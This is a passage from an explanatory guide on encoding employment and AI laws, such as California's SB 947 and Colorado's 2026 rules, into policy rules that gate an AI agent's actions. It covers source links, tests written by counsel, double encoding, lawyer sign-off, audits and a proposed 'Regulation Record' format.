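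In the mixed team that succeeded, the law student asked how the program's files worked together and then wrote instructions in the "if … else" form that the code would use. The two also kept checking that they had understood each other.

Vague wording caused another problem. Student loans survive bankruptcy unless repaying them would cause "undue hardship", which courts assess case by case. No team of computer scientists recognised the phrase as ambiguous, and most asked users whether they faced undue hardship. Five of the six mixed teams used the courts' standards but made them stricter than they are. A team encoding "commercially reasonable" could easily make that standard too strict for applicants who ask for a review.

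### Linking each rule to its source

The first safeguard is to link every rule to the clause it encodes and to counsel's written reading of that clause. This catches rules that have no source. Escher and colleagues mention that Colorado's system asked applicants for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a word that appeared in no legal text or supporting document. If the programmer had been required to enter a clause number before saving that question, the lack of a source would have been clear.

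The reading needs its own entry because the clause alone doesn't explain the rule. Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability by design*, point out that the path from a legal text to a rule implicitly contains an explanation of the code. For the retailer's dismissal rule, the entry might be:

```
rule       CA-DISMISS, version 3
clause     SB 947, duty to corroborate
reading    "Primarily relies" has no definition. Treat every
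           dismissal the agent proposes as covered, because
           the employer carries the burden of proof.
author     r.alvarez, employment counsel, 2027-05-04
policy     outside_document is ours, not the statute's
reopen if  a court or regulator interprets "primarily relies"
```

A link to a particular clause also helps if a court strikes down part of a law. The Colorado Department of Law included a severability clause in its August draft so that one invalid provision would not void the others. With xAI's lawsuit pending, a company may need to switch off one rule and keep the rest, which is difficult if a single rule combines several provisions.

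Linking a rule to a section of law doesn't show that the rule interprets the section correctly. Robodebt's designers could have cited a section of the social security law next to the averaging formula, and only a lawyer who read that section would have noticed that it did not support the formula.

### Tests that lawyers write before the code

Counsel can describe a set of cases and the correct result for each before an engineer writes anything. If counsel writes them afterwards, the existing rule tends to suggest which cases to try. Here are six cases that counsel might have written for the retailer's dismissal rule, with the verdict the rule actually gives:

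| Case | Counsel's answer | The rule's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A packer in Fresno, no report | Hold | Hold |
| A home worker in Sacramento who belongs to the Nevada office, no report | Hold | Hold |
| The manager who wants the dismissal wrote the report | Hold | Hold |
| The reviewer finds the score incomplete | Block | Block |
| After that finding, a second reviewer files a report that supports the score | Block | **Allow** |
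| An employee in Fresno resigns and the agent records it | Allow | **Hold** |

The rule checks only the latest report, so a manager who dislikes the first reviewer's answer can ask a second reviewer and get the dismissal through. The retailer added the block to prevent exactly that. The rule should instead block the dismissal if any valid report contains an adverse finding. Counsel then has to decide how a reviewer may correct a report filed by mistake. The rule also fails on resignations, but that failure is less serious, and a separate tool for recording them would fix it.

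These tests catch differences between the rule and what counsel intended. They should include actions the law permits, like the resignation, to check that the rule doesn't block them. The tests become more useful over time because the team can rerun them after every change. But they cover only the cases counsel thought of, and if counsel misread the statute, a rule that repeats the mistake will still pass.

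### Two encoders and a replay

Having a second person encode the clause without seeing the first version may expose choices that the first encoder made without noticing. The copyright experiment suggests comparing the two versions by their verdicts, not their wording. The dismissal rule uses five true-or-false predicates, so software can run both versions on all 32 combinations.

Suppose the second encoder understood the duty to corroborate but overlooked the ban on using an output that the reviewer rejects. The two versions agree on 31 combinations and differ on one, where a California employee's case has a valid report but the reviewer did not corroborate the dismissal. The first version blocks the call, while the second leaves it on hold. The encoders take that case to counsel, who can settle it in a few minutes.

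The comparison would not reveal the fault with the second report, because both versions accept the value of `corroborated` without checking how the software chose between two reports. Two encoders can also misread a text in the same way, as happened with cabin upgrades in the airline's compiled and hand-written rules. Double encoding also takes time. By one anecdotal estimate, a proficient encoder encodes four or five pages of legal text a day, so a second encoding of a 20-page statute adds about a week of work. A company might reserve double encoding for rules that affect someone's job, home or health.

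Replaying a rule over past calls, as NOMOS does, takes less work. It can wrongly flag a new review duty, but it works well when an existing rule changes. The team runs the old and new versions over last quarter's calls and checks only the calls where the verdicts differ. If an amendment should affect 11 of 900 calls but changes the verdict for 14, somebody has to explain the other three before the new version goes live.

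### Sign-off, known gaps and audits

A named lawyer should approve each version of a rule, and any later edit should cancel the approval. The lawyer then has to review changes that an engineer regards as technical, such as taking an employee's state from the office field instead of the payroll field. The approval requirement also gives the lawyer the authority to refuse a rule like Robodebt's, provided that a manager can't just get someone else to approve it.

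The lawyer's signature should cover the written reading of the law, the tests and their results, and an identifier for the exact version of the code. In half of Escher's mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing. In one team, an error appeared, the programmer reran the program with slightly different inputs and said it worked, and the law student agreed to submit it. A lawyer who can't read Cedar can still choose the inputs and compare each verdict with the written reading.

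Every rule will leave something out, such as dismissals on paper or by a supervisor's text message. A log of known gaps helps auditors decide where to look and keeps engineers from assuming that the rule covers everything. Each gap needs an owner, a temporary measure and a date for fixing it, or the log will become something like Colorado's 5,943 pages. The log also carries a legal risk. Colorado's 60-day period to cure a violation isn't available for knowing violations, and an entry that nobody acted on for a year could help show that the company knew. That risk is a reason to act on the entries, and perhaps to have counsel supervise the log, but going without a log wouldn't remove the gaps.

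All these checks start from the rule, but an audit of outcomes starts from people, such as former employees, rejected applicants and customers refused credit. The auditor works out what each person was owed and whether they got it. Colorado's auditor found the scale of the problem this way.

The rarer the cases a faulty rule affects, the larger the random sample an auditor needs to find one. If the rule affects 2% of cases, the auditor needs a sample of 149 cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one. If it affects one case in a thousand, as a rule about a particular illness might, the auditor needs almost 3,000 for the same chance. Auditors should therefore also select cases from small groups that have their own rules or exceptions.

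### Four Colorado texts in one year

Colorado's 2026 sequence shows how much work it takes to keep rules current even before a law applies. The Act replaced a 2024 law on discrimination by high-risk AI systems, so companies that had prepared for that law had to start again. The table shows the retailer's hiring rules under each of the four texts.

| Text | Main changes for the retailer | Rules to reopen |
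|---|---|---|
| Act, signed 14 May | Notice within 30 days; review on request by a trained person who can approve, modify or override | The notice timer and the review workflow, both new |
| Draft, 11 August | 10 days to confirm a review and 45 to finish it; specific "principal reasons" in the notice; no AI help with the review | Two more timers, the notice template and the block on agent calls during a review |
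| Interim draft, 6 October | No separate duty to state principal reasons; tools that only summarise or route information may help the reviewer; 15 days to answer questions about the tool | The template, the question timer and the block, which the retailer could relax |
| Rules adopted 19 November | AI "may not assist"; influence presumed without the outcome having to match the output | The block again, and the influence test of any company that had encoded the match |

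A company that implemented each text as it appeared would have written the block in August, relaxed it in October and restored it in November. A company that encoded the August presumption literally would have built a test for whether an outcome is "consistent" with a ranking and discarded it three months later. The retailer's predicate, which treats an application as covered if the agent ranked the applicants, remained valid under all four texts. Broad readings tend to last longer but lead to some unnecessary notices.

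According to ColoradoBiz, the Act lets people ask for corrections to inaccurate personal data, but employers do not have to correct opinions, predictions or scores. The correction workflow might therefore refuse an applicant who writes "my score is wrong", even though the applicant could equally be asking for human review. The intake form has to offer both correction and human review.

Rules based on the drafts did not need to go live, because the duties start on 1 January 2027. A team can keep them in a test system, labelled with the date of the draft, and use them to estimate the work ahead. It should not rely on the regulator's timetable. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* scheduled a revised draft for release by 23 September, but it came out on 6 October, after more than sixty comments.

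According to Moore & Van Allen, the adopted rules still need a formal opinion from the attorney general, filing with the Secretary of State, and publication, and they become final 20 days after publication. If they are published later than 12 December, the Act's duties will begin on 1 January before the rules are final. Counsel should decide now whether the company will follow the adopted text from that date even if it is not yet final.

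When the final text arrives, the team compares it with the previous version clause by clause, uses the links to list every rule tied to a changed clause, and asks counsel to reread those rules. Counsel updates the tests first, then the engineer changes the rule and replays recent calls through both versions of the rule. New clauses need a separate search, because no rule links to them yet. For example, the National Law Review reports that the adopted rules expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection. A lender whose list of tools contains only `refuse_loan` would have to add the tools that reject a repayment plan or send a debt to collectors.

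Each version of a rule also needs a start date, and the company has to keep the old versions. If the agent rejects an applicant on 30 December and a new version takes effect before HR sends the letter on 4 January, counsel has to decide which version governs the letter.

### The Regulation Record

A law can also change in effect while its wording stays the same, as Article 22 of the GDPR did when the Court of Justice decided SCHUFA. Sato (2026), in *Constitutional AI Protocol*, proposes a format that tries to handle both kinds of change. A "Regulation Record" sits between the legal text and Cedar. Compliance specialists write the record, and a compiler turns it into Cedar policies in a fixed way, so that any two compilers produce equivalent policies from the same record. A much simplified record for California's duty might contain:

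```
operative_clause   No dismissal that relies primarily on a system's
                   output until a person has corroborated it
legal_source       SB 947
trigger            terminate_employment
context field      corroborated (boolean)
effective_date     2027-07-01
review_trigger     amendment; ruling on "primarily relies"
endorsement        who endorsed the record, when, on what basis
```

The operative clause must be at most 500 characters of plain language that a compliance professional can follow without knowing Cedar. A lawyer could therefore check it quickly, though Colorado's definition of meaningful human review would probably need several records.

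Under the Sato draft of June 2026, software checks an official source at least once every 24 hours for amendments to the provision since the endorsement. It also checks for new rulings and guidance where a source for them exists. If something has changed, the software suspends the policy and alerts a person. Agents may not take new actions under the policy until the proper authority endorses the record again or a person overrides the suspension and records why. After 30 days without either, the software denies those actions outright.

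This would catch the error that Colorado's benefits system made for years, applying a rule with no current legal support, but only if the record was correct to begin with. It could also stop an agent merely because a legislature corrected a cross-reference. Its builder must make sure that a "suspended" status stops the action, because removing a Cedar `forbid` rule can let the action through.

Human-review laws fit the format imperfectly. Each endorsement must give one of four bases: the statute is clear, an official ruling interprets it, two of its provisions conflict, or the rule spans several statutes. The retailer's reading of "primarily relies" matches none of these because the phrase is undefined and no authority has interpreted it yet. The June draft also leaves open how software should choose between records when one session involves several jurisdictions, as when a Californian applies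 for a job in Denver.

The proposal has no official standing. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that develops internet standards. According to their front matter, such drafts may be cited only as "work in progress". They expire after six months, and the latest version of this one, dated 5 September 2026, expires on 5 March 2027. The task force's page for the parent document, Sato's *The Constitutional AI Protocol (CAP) for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), lists no area director, the official who would steer a draft towards approval. A company could still use the proposal's fields in its own records, especially the endorsement date and the list of events that reopen a rule.

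### What following the rules proves

If a regulator asks the retailer about a dismissal in September 2027, the retailer can use the log to show which version of the rule applied, what facts it used and what verdict it gave. If the log is reliable, it proves that the software followed the company's instructions or, in auditors' terms, that this part of the operating control worked. The written interpretation of the law, the tests and the signature show that the company took care over those instructions. That can matter where the company has the burden of proof, as it does under SB 947, and it may help show that a violation was not knowing.

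None of this proves that the instructions were lawful. A court compares what happened to the employee with the statute, and the encoded rule is only the company's interpretation of that statute. A perfect log of Robodebt would have shown the software applying the same unlawful formula to everyone. The log also doesn't prove that the recorded facts were true, and a stored approval doesn't prove that the reviewer thought about the case.

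Sato's June draft goes further and provides that actions under a valid endorsement "are shielded from retroactive liability", with the audit record as evidence. A technical specification cannot grant that protection, though a legislature or a regulator authorized by one can.

Under Colorado's Privacy Act, a company can ask the attorney general for an opinion letter about something it plans to do, according to WilmerHale's *Colorado AG Finalizes New Rules For CPA* (2024). If the attorney general later brings a case, the company can plead good-faith reliance on the letter, a defence that the office's general guidance doesn't provide. The attorney general doesn't normally investigate the facts in a request, so a letter about an approval rule would presumably protect a company only if the rule worked as the company had described it. Colorado's new rules on automated decisions still await a formal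 opinion, but that opinion concerns whether the rules are lawful and won't approve any company's translation of them.

People can also trust a decision too much because it is well documented. Citron warns that hearing officers tend to presume a computer's decision is correct. A dismissed employee who faces a signed, versioned log may struggle to argue that the rule behind it misreads the statute. Giving the employee the clause and counsel's reading along with the verdict would make that argument possible, though many companies will hesitate to disclose legal advice. A separate statement of the reading, written to be disclosed, would avoid part of that difficulty.

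The records can also be used against the company. If its interpretation of the law turns out to be wrong, the log shows every employee to whom the company applied it.
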